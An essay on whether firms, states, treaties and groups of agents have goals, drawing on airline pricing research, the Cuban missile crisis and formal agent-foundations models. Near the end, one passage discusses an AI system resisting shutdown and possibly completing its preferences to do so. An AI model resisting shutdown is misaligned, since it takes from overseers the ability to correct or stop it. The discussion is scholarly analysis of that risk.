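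The comparison with a market has a legal difficulty, because only a legal person can own property or enter into a contract. If the firm is the common party to all these contracts, the law must treat it as something more than the individuals in it. But a legal person need not have goals, so this objection does not show that firms seek profit. A more serious problem is that many decisions inside firms cannot be written into enforceable contracts. Gibbons explains that this is why Cyert and March's side payments so often take the form of policies. An account of the firm that considers only its contracts will miss these understandings about policy.

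Even if "the company wants profit" is read as a claim about the company's owners, recent evidence suggests it is often false. *What Do Shareholders Want?* (Ericson, 2026) asked a representative sample of people how they would vote on shareholder resolutions about a firm's objective. Only 7% would have voted for pure profit maximisation. In the working-paper version, the median respondent was indifferent between 44 cents of profit and a dollar of benefit to consumers, although people who owned stocks gave consumers less weight than people who did not. Survey respondents bear no consequences for their answers, and most shareholders never get to vote on such a question, but the result makes it harder to assume that profit is simply the goal owners share.

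An observer also cannot reliably infer a firm's aim from how it pays its managers. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that a firm with a social mission may do best to hire a manager who cares about the mission and then tie that manager's pay strongly to profit, so that neither aim crowds out the other. An observer who saw only the pay contract would think the firm pursued only profit.

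### How one airline sets its fares

Pricing is a good place to compare these theories, because prices are easy to observe and economists have a precise account of what a profit-maximising firm would charge. The most detailed evidence comes from a large US airline that opened its records to researchers on condition of anonymity. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Organizational Structure and Pricing* that a model of the airline as a single decision-maker does not describe its fares well. The details here come from the January 2023 revision of their working paper, which covers nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years. The researchers had the airline's bookings, website searches, demand forecasts and the code of its pricing program.

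No single person or department at the airline decides what a seat will cost. The price emerges in steps:

1. The network planning department chooses the routes and the number of seats.
2. The pricing department draws up a menu of possible fares, with conditions such as buying two weeks ahead.
3. The revenue management department forecasts how many people will want to fly at each price.
4. A program combines these inputs and decides how many seats to release at each fare on the menu.

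The departments can easily block one another's plans. If the pricing department adds a $50 sale fare but the forecasts predict strong demand later, the program may release no seats at that price, so the sale never happens.

The program is crude. It treats each flight in isolation, ignores competitors' prices, and lumps all future demand into one period, as if the fare could not be changed later, although the program runs every day. Its code has hardly changed in 25 years.

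The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If it is less than 1, demand is "inelastic", and a higher price would bring in more money from fewer customers, so a seller who wants profit should never charge such a price. But according to the revenue management department's own models, demand was inelastic at the lowest fare on the menu in 98% of the sample, and the program defaults to that fare whenever a flight has plenty of empty seats.

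The department's analysts know about this problem but control neither the menu nor the program, so they inflate their forecasts, which makes the program hold back cheap seats for customers who may never come. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that forecasts exceeded actual demand by 15% on average, and by nearly 25% in the early weeks of sale. With the inflated forecasts, 38% of flights were priced where demand is inelastic according to the department's models, a large improvement on the 98% without them.

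The analysts slanted their forecasts to influence a decision, apparently for the good of the company. Cyert and March predicted this kind of slanting, but they expected it to come from conflicting interests, and the researchers found no sign of conflict in the measures the airline uses to judge its departments. The behaviour fits Simon's picture better, in which people with a shared aim divide up a problem too large for any of them and the pieces do not quite fit together.

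The researchers then simulated what would happen if the airline set its fares differently. In the table, each outcome under current practice equals 100. "Benefit" is the difference between what travellers were willing to pay and what they paid.

| | Revenue | Seats sold | Benefit to leisure travellers | Benefit to business travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
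| Pricing department removes the fares that are too low | 95.1 | 76.5 | 59.8 | 98.7 |
| One central decision-maker with accurate forecasts | 114.3 | 97.8 | 108.1 | 76.7 |

Removing the "irrational" fares would lose the airline about 5% of its revenue, because the pricing department would be matching its fares to distorted forecasts. Correcting the forecasts alone would also reduce revenue. Each department is therefore doing roughly the best it can, given what the others do, but a central decision-maker would earn 14% more.

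The airline could not easily gain the whole 14%. The researchers could calculate the central solution only for routes with at most two flights a day, and it leaves out the cost of reorganising. Even for the smallest flights, choosing fares and seat allocations together would mean searching through more than 10<sup>1000</sup> combinations. A defender of the textbook view can fairly say that the airline maximises profit as far as anyone can. But an outsider would then have to know about the departments and the program to predict a fare, and the textbook view was attractive because it made such knowledge unnecessary.

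An outsider who ignores how a firm works internally can also misjudge its customers. When the researchers inferred travellers' demand by assuming that the airline chose its fares optimally, they got an average elasticity close to 4. Without that assumption, the estimate was close to 1. The behavioural concept of the firm is evidently better for estimating what air travellers are willing to pay. Edward Mason had doubted in 1952 that this newer concept was any better for the purposes of economic analysis, and Simon recalled in his Nobel lecture that Mason, Milton Friedman and other leading economists had placed the behavioural theory of the firm outside economics altogether.

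### Retail chains that charge the same everywhere

One airline might be unusual, but Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow studied many firms in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), using scanner data from food stores, drugstores and mass merchandisers. They compared what each chain charged for the same product in different stores and estimated how sensitive each store's customers were to price.

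In the standard model, a shop facing demand with constant elasticity *e* (above 1) and unit cost *c* makes the most profit at a price of *c* × *e*/(*e* − 1). An item that costs $2 should sell for $3 where the elasticity is 3, and for $4 where customers are less price-sensitive and the elasticity is 2. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that price sensitivity varied a great deal between stores of the same chain, but most chains charged nearly the same prices in all of them. They estimated that this lost the median chain about $16 million a year in profit. People in the industry often attributed the practice to managerial inertia or worries about the brand's image.

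Uniform prices might be more profitable than they look. A chain may not be able to measure each store's demand precisely enough to act on it, and in some theoretical models a commitment to uniform prices softens competition between chains. The $16 million estimate of lost profit therefore assumes that the chain could have known what the researchers worked out and that its rivals would not have reacted.

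Chains whose customers were less sensitive to price did, however, charge more on average than other chains, broadly as the profit-maximising model predicts. So these companies look much more like profit-maximisers when they set their general level of prices than when they decide what a particular store should charge.

### Whether competition makes firms maximise profit

Economists often answer evidence about what goes on inside firms with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that it doesn't matter how managers make decisions, because firms whose behaviour is far from profit-maximising will tend to go out of business. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. Armen Alchian had made a related argument in 1950, but drew a more careful conclusion. He pointed out that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the greatest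 profit possible.

The argument works best when firms differ in how they operate, when successful firms keep their practices or others copy them for long enough to matter, and when there is enough competition that firms that do worse suffer for it. A street market with dozens of similar stalls may come close to meeting these conditions. A stallholder who regularly charges too little to cover costs will soon go out of business, even if nobody in the market has ever calculated how sales respond to price.

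Airlines do not meet the first condition. Hortaçsu and colleagues found from job advertisements that all the major US airlines, including low-cost carriers and recent start-ups, separate pricing from revenue management in the same way. Hotels, cruise lines and car rental firms do so too. Competition cannot favour a better arrangement if no firm has tried one, and the shared booking systems that airlines sell tickets through make it hard for any one of them to be very different. The pricing errors were also somewhat larger on routes where the airline faced a non-stop competitor. This counts against the selection argument but does not refute it, because airlines go bankrupt as whole companies, not route by route.

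Large retail chains illustrate Alchian's caution. A chain that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year can forgo $16 million indefinitely, especially if its rivals do the same.

With only a few competitors, selection may even work against firms that try to maximise profit. Brady's *Sales or Profits* (2025) reviews theoretical work on markets with two firms, including a finding by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd that owners can gain by rewarding managers for sales as well as profit. Suppose two firms make the same product at $40 a unit, and the market price in dollars is 160 minus the total number of units they sell. If both maximise profit, each sells 40 units at $80 and earns $1,600. Now suppose one owner pays the manager partly for sales, so that the manager sells 60 units. The other firm's most profitable response is to cut back to 30. The price falls to $70, and the firm that rewards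 sales earns $1,800 while the profit-maximiser earns $900. The more profitable firm is therefore not always the one trying harder to make a profit. If both owners adopt such a scheme, each firm sells 48 units and earns $1,152, less than if neither had adopted it.

Trying to maximise can also hurt a firm's chances of survival, because it takes time and information that the firm may not have. Harter (2014) writes in *Herbert Simon on organizational decision-making for long-term survival* that Simon thought organisations struggle to survive much as organisms do, but can consciously decide how to adapt. Harter adds that the optimising methods many experts recommend are so unrealistic that following them may threaten an organisation's survival.

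Even where selection removes unprofitable firms, it does not show that any survivor has profit as its goal. The survivors could all be following fixed routines that happen to be profitable, just as a tree's leaves end up in the sun without seeking it. The difference between these firms and ones that pursue profit would show only when conditions changed and the profit-seekers looked for new ways to earn it. Friedman could ignore this difference because he wanted to predict prices and quantities for whole industries, but it matters for predicting what a particular company will do under a new law.

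### Why the answer varies with the decision

Each of these theories seems right about some of a firm's decisions, but none describes everything a firm does. A retail chain can respond to its customers when it sets its overall price level and neglect them when it sets the price of soup in one town. The airline's analysts worked around a faulty program to bring in more revenue, so they pursued an end flexibly, as Pettit requires of an agent. But the company as a whole kept the program for decades.

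The evidence suggests that firms pursue profit most effectively when one office controls the decision, the results come back quickly, and someone is able to do the calculation. They do worse when several departments each control part of the decision, or when the loss is too small or too hard to measure for anyone to notice. Where members also disagree about what they want, as in the business school or the universities that Cohen and his co-authors studied, bargaining and timing probably explain more of the outcome.

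How a firm searches for options matters even more when it has more than one objective. Albert and Csaszar (2026) simulated firms that pursue both financial and social aims and improve their strategy in small steps from their current one. They argue that a firm's preferences affect its search only through the rules of thumb it uses to act on them. A firm might therefore sincerely adopt a social aim and still miss the strategies that would best serve that aim.

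How goal-directed a firm is therefore varies from one kind of decision to another. The assumption that an airline wants profit is probably a fair guide to whether it will keep flying a route that loses money every year, but a poor guide to the fare for a particular seat next Tuesday. To predict that fare, an observer would do better to ask how the forecasts reach the pricing program.

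## Whether states and treaties have goals

A company that loses money for long enough usually disappears. States face much weaker pressure of that kind, yet people talk about what China fears or France wants as freely as they say a company wants profit. The case that treaties have goals of their own seems weaker, but under international law each treaty has a purpose that governments are supposed to respect.

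### The state as a person, or as if it were one

Most scholars of international relations write about states as having beliefs and interests, but if asked, they are reluctant to say they mean it literally. *The State as Person in International Theory* (Wendt 2004) calls this the "as if" view, in which "Russia wants a buffer zone" is shorthand for what certain presidents, generals and diplomats say and do. Even Robert Gilpin, a leading theorist of power politics between states, concluded that "the state does not really exist".

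Alexander Wendt thinks that states really are persons in at least one sense. On his account, a full person is an intentional system, is an organism and is conscious. An intentional system has a lasting identity, beliefs about its surroundings, consistently ordered desires and the ability to choose rationally based on those beliefs and desires. This is close to List's definition of an agent, with consistency added. Wendt argues that states are intentional systems, that they are at most "superorganisms" like beehives, and that they cannot be conscious if everything is ultimately physical. Only the first of these claims bears on whether states have goals.

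Wendt's main positive argument is that treating states as persons helps so much in making sense of world politics that it would be a miracle if the idea referred to nothing real. This resembles List's argument from indispensability and has a similar weakness. Wendt largely takes for granted that theories treating states as persons succeed, and a false model can also work well, as when sailors navigated for centuries by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth.

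Wendt also gives several reasons why nobody can translate talk of a state's intentions into talk of its members' intentions:

- The translation is circular, because the members are citizens, and being a citizen already presupposes a state.
- People often carry out a policy they do not themselves intend, for example because they fear punishment or want to avoid conflict.
- A state's intention can survive a complete change of personnel.
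- No individual can wage a war or impose sanctions alone, and people can only intend what they can control.

The point about personnel is the most useful for prediction, but it holds better for some intentions than for others. Wendt's example is the American invasion of Iraq, which he thinks depended relatively little on which members held the intention. Many people would say it depended heavily on who was president. The point about control is weaker, since a president can intend a war by intending to order it.

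Wendt tries to fit all this into a purely physical world by appealing to "supervenience", a relation in which one set of facts determines another. He says that two states whose members had identical intentions would themselves have identical intentions, although many different combinations of members' intentions could produce the same state intentions. This is too simple as it stands, since List and Pettit's two like-minded courts reach opposite verdicts because their voting procedures differ. A state's intentions must therefore also depend on its procedures, unless people's acceptance of those procedures counts among their intentions.

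List's conditions for agency do not depend on whether other governments recognise the state. When Wendt wrote, Somalia was legally a state although no government controlled its territory. Taiwan was the better candidate for agency under these conditions because it had an effective government, even though most other states did not recognise it.

Wendt admits that the as-if view has a political attraction. If states are nothing more than their members, it seems to follow that only individuals ultimately have rights, and nobody can justify a war by what the state itself is owed. Someone who thinks states are real agents needs another reason to reject that justification, such as the obvious one that having a goal does not give an agent a right to achieve it. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, expresses doubt that any state is ever the perfect corporate agent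 he describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. It is easier to judge how far a real government falls short of that standard by looking at a particular decision.

### Why the United States blockaded Cuba

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy and a small group of advisers debated in secret for about a week before he announced a naval blockade of the island. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) explains this decision in three ways, each based on a different model of what a government is.

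The unitary-actor model treats the United States as a single decision-maker that wanted the missiles gone without a nuclear war. The country had six broad options: do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, approach Fidel Castro secretly, invade, bomb the missiles, or blockade the island. Doing nothing would have left the missiles in place, and an attack would have killed Soviet soldiers and invited retaliation. A blockade showed resolve, used American naval superiority in the Caribbean, and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

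This explanation is persuasive, but it doesn't show why the advisers gave up on a limited air strike against the missiles alone, which Kennedy favoured at first. It is also too easy to produce. If Kennedy had bombed the sites, an analyst could have said that the United States wanted to destroy the missiles before they were ready to fire. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the book that grew out of the article, Graham Allison joked that an imaginative analyst can find goals that make any pattern of behaviour look optimal. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem.

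In the organisational model, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations, each with its own routines, and leaders can choose only from what these organisations know and can do. This explains much about when the missiles in Cuba were discovered. On 4 October a committee decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight took place ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly it. If the argument had lasted another few weeks, Kennedy might have learned of the missiles only after they were ready to fire.

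The model also explains why the limited air strike looked unattractive. The Air Force had prepared for a much larger attack and could not promise to destroy every missile. According to Allison, civilian experts reexamined this during the second week of the crisis and concluded that a limited strike could probably have worked. But routines do not explain the choice itself, because the Air Force had a plan ready just as the Navy did.

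The bargaining model focuses on individual officials, who have different jobs, worries and degrees of influence. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, supported a blockade, as did the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the president's close aide Theodore Sorensen. Supporters of an air strike included the military chiefs, whose advice the president had trusted less since the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. This helps explain why the president, who first leaned towards bombing, chose a blockade.

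The bargaining model needs detailed evidence about who wanted what, and in 1969 much of that evidence came from participants with reputations to protect. The model also tends to leave out what the officials agreed on. Nearly all of them thought the missiles had to be removed from Cuba, though they disagreed fiercely about how to do it.

Scholars have criticised both the models and the history. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of Allison's book, co-written with Philip Zelikow, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He contends that the book does not explain the crisis and leaves some of the original conceptual problems unresolved.

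The models are still useful as a set of questions, because each explains a different part of the decision. An observer who knew only that the United States wanted the missiles removed could have predicted a forceful response. To predict a blockade rather than an air strike, the observer would also have needed to know what the Air Force thought it could do and whom the president trusted.

A state can have goals even when people in its government bargain over what to do, as long as some procedure settles the question. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had the authority to end the argument, and military commanders and ambassadors then carried out his decision, whatever they would have preferred. There would be much less reason to call a government an agent if its ministries each kept pursuing their own policy after the decision.

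### What lawyers mean by a treaty's purpose

In 1928 the leading powers signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy. Japan, one of the signatories, invaded Manchuria three years later. It was up to other governments to notice the invasion, object to it and respond. The text of the pact meets none of List's three conditions. Its sentences have meaning only because people interpret them, they stay the same whatever happens, and they cannot act on anything.

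Lawyers speak of a treaty's "object and purpose". The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main code on how treaties work, uses the phrase in several places. Article 31 requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. Suppose two governments sign a treaty to destroy their stocks of a weapon, and one of them sells its entire stock to a third country before ratifying. The treaty's terms do not yet bind the seller, but the sale has defeated the treaty's purpose. In 2002 the United States, which had signed the International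 Criminal Court's treaty in 2000, notified the United Nations that it would not join the court and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature.

A treaty's purpose belongs to the governments that made it. Interpreters start with what those governments jointly put on record in the text, including the preamble, and also consider later agreements and practice among the parties. The Vienna Convention lets them consult the negotiating records to confirm their reading, or if the meaning remains unclear. They do not usually ask what each government privately hoped to gain. One may have signed to win foreign aid, and another to embarrass a rival. The purpose is thus a joint commitment that interpreters reconstruct, possibly long after all its negotiators have died.

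Governments can also state more than one aim in a treaty. The preamble of the 1946 whaling convention mentions both conserving whale stocks and making possible the orderly development of the whaling industry. When Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling in the Antarctic, it stressed conservation, while Japan stressed the use of whales as a resource. In its 2014 judgment, the court held that the commission set up under the convention could emphasise either objective but could not alter the convention's object and purpose. The dispute was about what governments had committed themselves to, and no one had to assume that the convention had goals of its own.

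### The organisations that treaties create

A treaty can create an organisation, and the organisation may be an agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, set up a permanent body in The Hague with its own staff, including inspectors. The body collects governments' declarations of the weapons they hold, compares these with what its inspectors find, and works to have all the weapons destroyed. It therefore has something like beliefs, a goal and a way of acting on the world.

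Other treaty bodies are weaker candidates for agency. Governments have never agreed on voting rules for the annual conference under the UN climate convention, so it decides by consensus, and a few determined objectors can block a decision. Wendt considers international organisations and the European Union less capable of agency than states, because they are institutionalised but decentralised.

Many theories of international relations treat international organizations, even those with large staffs, as only tools that states use to pursue their interests. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) object that they could find no detailed empirical study that supports this view. Studies of the World Bank consistently found that it had a culture and agendas of its own, and studies of UN peacekeeping described a UN agenda that often conflicted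 with those of member states.

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore trace this independence to the authority of bureaucracies in modern life. People defer to officials who apply impersonal rules, and those officials help decide what counts as "development" or who is a "refugee". The same respect for rules can make an organisation so attached to its procedures that it neglects its mission.

The UN refugee agency is one of their examples of an organisation whose autonomy and authority grew. It began work in 1951 with a three-year mandate, and governments expected it to concentrate on legal protection, mostly for people displaced in Europe. Governments were reluctant to pay for relief work, so its first head raised money from the Ford Foundation, an American charity. The agency later worked around the world and began helping people displaced within their own countries, who are not refugees under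 the 1951 refugee convention because they have not crossed a border.

The agency's wider mission may simply reflect what governments came to want, since they renewed its mandate and paid most of its bills. But the Ford Foundation grant looks more like the flexible pursuit of a goal, because the agency found another source of money when its founders would not provide enough. The evidence that the goal was the agency's own is stronger if later heads, with different backgrounds, kept pushing in the same direction.

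Economists' theory of principals and delegates allows for organisations that depart from their founders' wishes. Barnett and Finnemore point out that the theory cannot predict how an organisation will depart from them, because the analyst must first specify what the organisation wants. They add that a single organisation may contain several agendas, in which case "the agency wants" is as ambiguous as "the firm wants". The founders can also be hard to identify, because existing international organisations now create most new ones.

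### Goals and functions

Hearts circulate blood without having any goal. Biologists call circulating blood the heart's function, and some philosophers think institutions have functions in much the same sense. Hindriks and Guala (2019), in *The Functions of Institutions*, use "etiological function" for an effect that explains why something exists and persists. On this account, a thing has the function F if it is there because it does F and F happens because it is there.

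For institutions, they think this effect is cooperation. Suppose two drivers, Ann and Bob, often meet at a crossroads. If Ann always gives way, Bob has an unfair advantage, and if each tosses a coin, they will sometimes both go at once and crash. A traffic light solves both problems, because once each driver expects the other to stop at red and go on green, neither gains by doing anything else. The practice persists because of its benefits, even if both drivers care only about getting home.

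An institution's function can therefore differ from what its members want and from what its founders wrote down. A university's official aim may be to produce and spread knowledge, while its professors want prestige and its president has pet projects. The university might persist because its degrees help employers identify capable applicants. An unjust institution can also have a function. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala suggest that gender norms might persist because they help couples organise their lives, even though most of the benefits go to men. They use a different term, "teleological function", for the value that an institution secures or that people think it should secure.

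Larue (2025), in *Against Guala and Hindriks' Functionalist Theory of Institutions*, objects that the theory cannot predict which solution a society will adopt, such as driving on the left or on the right. The theory also implies that every workable solution is equally beneficial, so it has trouble explaining why some institutions last and others fade. Larue adds that the theory lacks historical support, and Hindriks and Guala concede that institutions often emerge haphazardly.

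The origin of treaties is easier to explain, because governments create them deliberately. But someone who claims that an arms treaty's function is to reassure rivals should have evidence that the parties stay in it for that reassurance. They might stay only because membership places no burden on them.

The statement that a state seeks security could describe a function rather than a goal. Wendt observes that states resist decay much as organisms do, by maintaining a boundary and directing their members' behaviour towards the state's survival. Border guards, courts and tax offices could help a state survive even if none of its procedures aimed at survival. The Cuban missile crisis offers better evidence of a goal, because the American government identified a threat, compared several ways of removing it and chose one.

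### Whether a system's purpose is what it does

A knife that does not cut fails at its function and is a bad knife. Burelli, in *What's Wrong with Dysfunctional Institutions*, asks whether the same reasoning applies to institutions. This reasoning seems to conflict with British management consultant Stafford Beer's well-known maxim, "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). Harish (2022), in the post *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID*, quotes Beer's reasoning that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do.

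In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer described waiting for a car repair while the manufacturer slowly moved spare parts from one garage to another. The company may have seen this as a way to avoid tying up money in stock, but Beer saw it as a system for not supplying spare parts. He admitted that such examples might be absurd, but thought they supported his view that observers attribute purposes to systems.

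The blogger Scott Alexander criticized the maxim on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025. He argued that if it were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would be to cure two-thirds of them, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. In his view, the hospital tries to cure as many patients as it can but finds this difficult, and the emissions are a side effect. He thought people use the maxim in practice to present a system's worst effect as its secret aim.

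People disagree partly about what the maxim means. The blogger nelhage (2025) distinguishes the advice to study what a system does, whatever anyone says about it, from the suggestion that persistent harm is evidence of hidden intent. The advice is close to a truism, though useful to engineers, while the suggestion needs other evidence to support it.

Aashish Reddy defends a more limited use of the maxim in *Come On Scott Alexander*. He thinks it is reasonable to infer a system's purpose from its results when those results come from how it is organised and it could be organised differently, as with a civil service that is slow because it rewards caution. This doesn't apply to a hospital's failures to cure cancer, which come from the difficulty of the task. He also argues that systems have purposes but only individuals have goals, since goals depend on mental states. But this assumes that an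 organisation cannot have goals, which List and Wendt dispute. Reddy uses "purpose" to mean an implicit justification for the system's continued existence, which is close to Hindriks and Guala's idea of a function.

Alexander's most useful contribution is a test from a follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. If someone offered the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, the hospital would eventually adopt it, but it would refuse a way to bring the cure rate back down to two-thirds. Similarly, Iran's intelligence service has consistently failed to keep Israeli agents out, but anyone who knows it is trying to can predict that it will question security staff and intercept messages. An institution can therefore have a goal that it consistently fails to achieve, contrary to what Beer's reasoning implies.

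The test does not always give a clear answer. Alexander imagines a charity that could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive a high salary. The board, staff and donors would accept cutting the salary, but the chief executive would not. The charity's actions are then a compromise between people with different aims, as Cyert and March would have expected, and the charity may have no single goal.

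Nobody can run this test on the text of a treaty, because the text stays the same even if someone proposes a better way to prevent war. But an inspectorate can respond to such a proposal. If its staff learned of a sensor that would detect more cheating at a lower cost, they could ask for it, though the governments that pay for the inspections could refuse.

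## Formal tests of when many agents count as one

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, usually treat a single agent as something with a utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a numerical score, and the agent chooses the option whose outcomes score highest on average, given its beliefs. If a charity's decisions fit a utility function, an observer can predict them without tracking what the board, staff and donors each want. Otherwise, the charity may be only a compromise among these groups, with terms that change from one decision to the next.

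### Adding up the members' preferences

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group that serves its members well must have a utility function of a particular kind. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state the theorem for several principals who share a delegate, which could be a company or a robot. It has two conditions:

- The principals agree on how likely each outcome is, whatever the delegate does.
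- The delegate acts in a "Pareto-optimal" way, meaning that no alternative would make one principal better off without making another worse off.

The delegate must then act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions. For two principals this is *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>, with weights that stay fixed over time. The theorem does not determine the weights, so the principals still have to bargain over them.

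Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell illustrate this with a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob, who each get 20 units of utility from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. If each owner's utility has a weight of one-half, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one of them scores 15, so the robot splits it. It splits the cake whenever both weights are between one-third and two-thirds. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the owner with the larger weight.

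The theorem fails if the owners have different beliefs. Suppose neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Before seeing it, they could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, compared with 20 from splitting it. No robot with fixed weights can carry out this agreement, because the colour makes no difference to how much either owner enjoys the cake. Critch and Russell show that under any fixed weights at least one owner expects 20 or less.

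A Pareto-optimal delegate has to change its principals' weights as it learns. It multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the delegate then observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice had assigned a probability of 0.9 to the cake being red, while Bob had assigned 0.1. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 for Bob. Alice now has nine times Bob's weight, so the delegate gives her the cake. Critch (2017) derived this rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* with a larger case in mind, that of two countries deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together or race to build their own.

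Businesses already make such agreements. When a buyer and a seller disagree about a company's prospects, they sometimes make part of the price depend on its later profits. An observer who inferred the priorities of a group with such an agreement from its early decisions would mispredict its later ones, because influence passes to whoever forecast better. We can still describe the group as one agent with one utility function. It acts like someone who believes that a coin toss at the start determined whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs about the world are true, and that only the winner's enjoyment counts. Neither Alice nor Bob believes this, so although the description is mathematically convenient, we learn little from it about what the group thinks.

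The rule also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that whoever loses the bet will honour the agreement, even though Bob has a strong reason to renegotiate once he has seen a red cake.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Some groups never agree on weights and instead let each member veto any change. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used such a committee to show that a group can behave sensibly without a utility function. Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, own a joint venture that can put its factory at any of three sites. The table shows how much each owner values each site.

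| Site | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 3 | 1 |

Under the rule in Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), each owner approves any move that doesn't leave it worse off. The venture will move from X to Z, since Alpha gains and Beta loses nothing. It will never move to Y, because Alpha would lose. If it starts at Y, it will stay there, because Beta would lose if it left.

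No utility function describes this behaviour. The venture moves from X to Z, so Z would have to score higher than X. But it does not move between X and Y, or between Y and Z, in either direction, so Y would have to score the same as both X and Z, which is impossible if Z scores higher than X.

Decision theorists often argue that a system without a utility function can be cheated. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. This cannot happen to the joint venture, because neither owner ever approves a loss, so any series of approved moves leaves both at least as well off as when they started.

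Wentworth argues that, more generally, a committee whose members all have vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences are not circular. The number of members it needs is called the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two for the joint venture. But a system with such preferences need not contain a committee, since one person who cares about two things and refuses to trade one off against the other would behave the same way.

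The decisions of a committee like this depend on its history. Two ventures with identical owners will end up in different places if one starts at X and the other at Y, so an observer who finds the factory at Y cannot conclude that the owners prefer Y to Z. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, whose behaviour depends on how past trades have distributed wealth among the traders. If Jensen and Meckling were right that a firm behaves like a market, a firm could waste nothing and still have no utility function.

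### Whether the members would give up their vetoes

Avoiding losses is a low standard, because the joint venture may still be missing gains. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker sees no compelling reason why a system that nobody can exploit should stop depending on its history. The other thinks the reason is obvious, and expects highly capable AI systems not to pass up "free valuables". Wentworth later accepted the second speaker's view, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members of such a committee would bargain towards a single utility function.

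Suppose Alpha and Beta think their factory is equally likely to start at X or Y. They expect one later offer to move it, either from X to Y or from Y to Z, depending on where it starts. With their vetoes they would refuse either offer, so each owner's expected score is 1.5.

Now suppose they sign a contract before they know where they will start. Alpha promises not to veto a move from X to Y, and Beta promises not to veto a move from Y to Z. The factory will then end up at Y or Z with equal probability, instead of at X or Y. Alpha's average score rises to 2 and Beta's stays at 1.5, so a small payment from Alpha would give Beta a reason to sign. In Wentworth and Lorell's version, members approve only moves that they all strictly prefer, and the contract benefits everyone without a payment.

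If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the members can randomise. Suppose the venture at X has only a 50% chance of receiving its offer, while the venture at Y always receives one. Beta's promise should then take effect with probability one-half, which again keeps the chance of ending up at Y the same.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that members can gain from such a contract whenever the group prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. If no such three options exist, the group's choices already fit a utility function. A group that signs every worthwhile contract should therefore end up behaving like a single agent. They challenge economists who think real markets do not behave this way, saying that anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge for it.

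They admit the argument is not rigorous. It assumes the members agree about which offers are likely to come up, and that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The contract also has to be enforced, because if the factory starts at Y, Beta has to accept a worse site and gets nothing more in return. A court could hold two companies to such a contract, but governments often have no court to turn to, and many of the promises that hold a firm together are too vague for a court to enforce. A group of members with vetoes will probably come closest to acting as one agent where they can make binding deals before they know who will lose by them.

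The argument also bears on a proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they will not resist being shut down. Wentworth and Lorell think such a system would have an incentive to complete its preferences. Their claim is less convincing for a single agent than for a committee, whose members could each gain from a deal.

### A theory that works at every level

Harsanyi's theorem and the veto committee both start from members who are already agents with their own utility functions. But a member of a group may be a group too. A state contains ministries, which contain departments, which contain people. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls this pattern "hierarchical agency" and argues that it lacks a good mathematical theory.

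Kulveit mainly wants the theory to use the same kind of mathematical object at every level. If it represents an employee by a set of beliefs and goals, it should represent the company that way too. A theory in which employees are agents but the company is a contract, as it was for Jensen and Meckling, does not qualify. The theory should also allow a company and its staff to believe different things, and allow agents at one level to have goals about those at another, as when a company wants more loyal employees. Kulveit would even like it to express what it means for a larger agent to be kind to the smaller ones that compose it.

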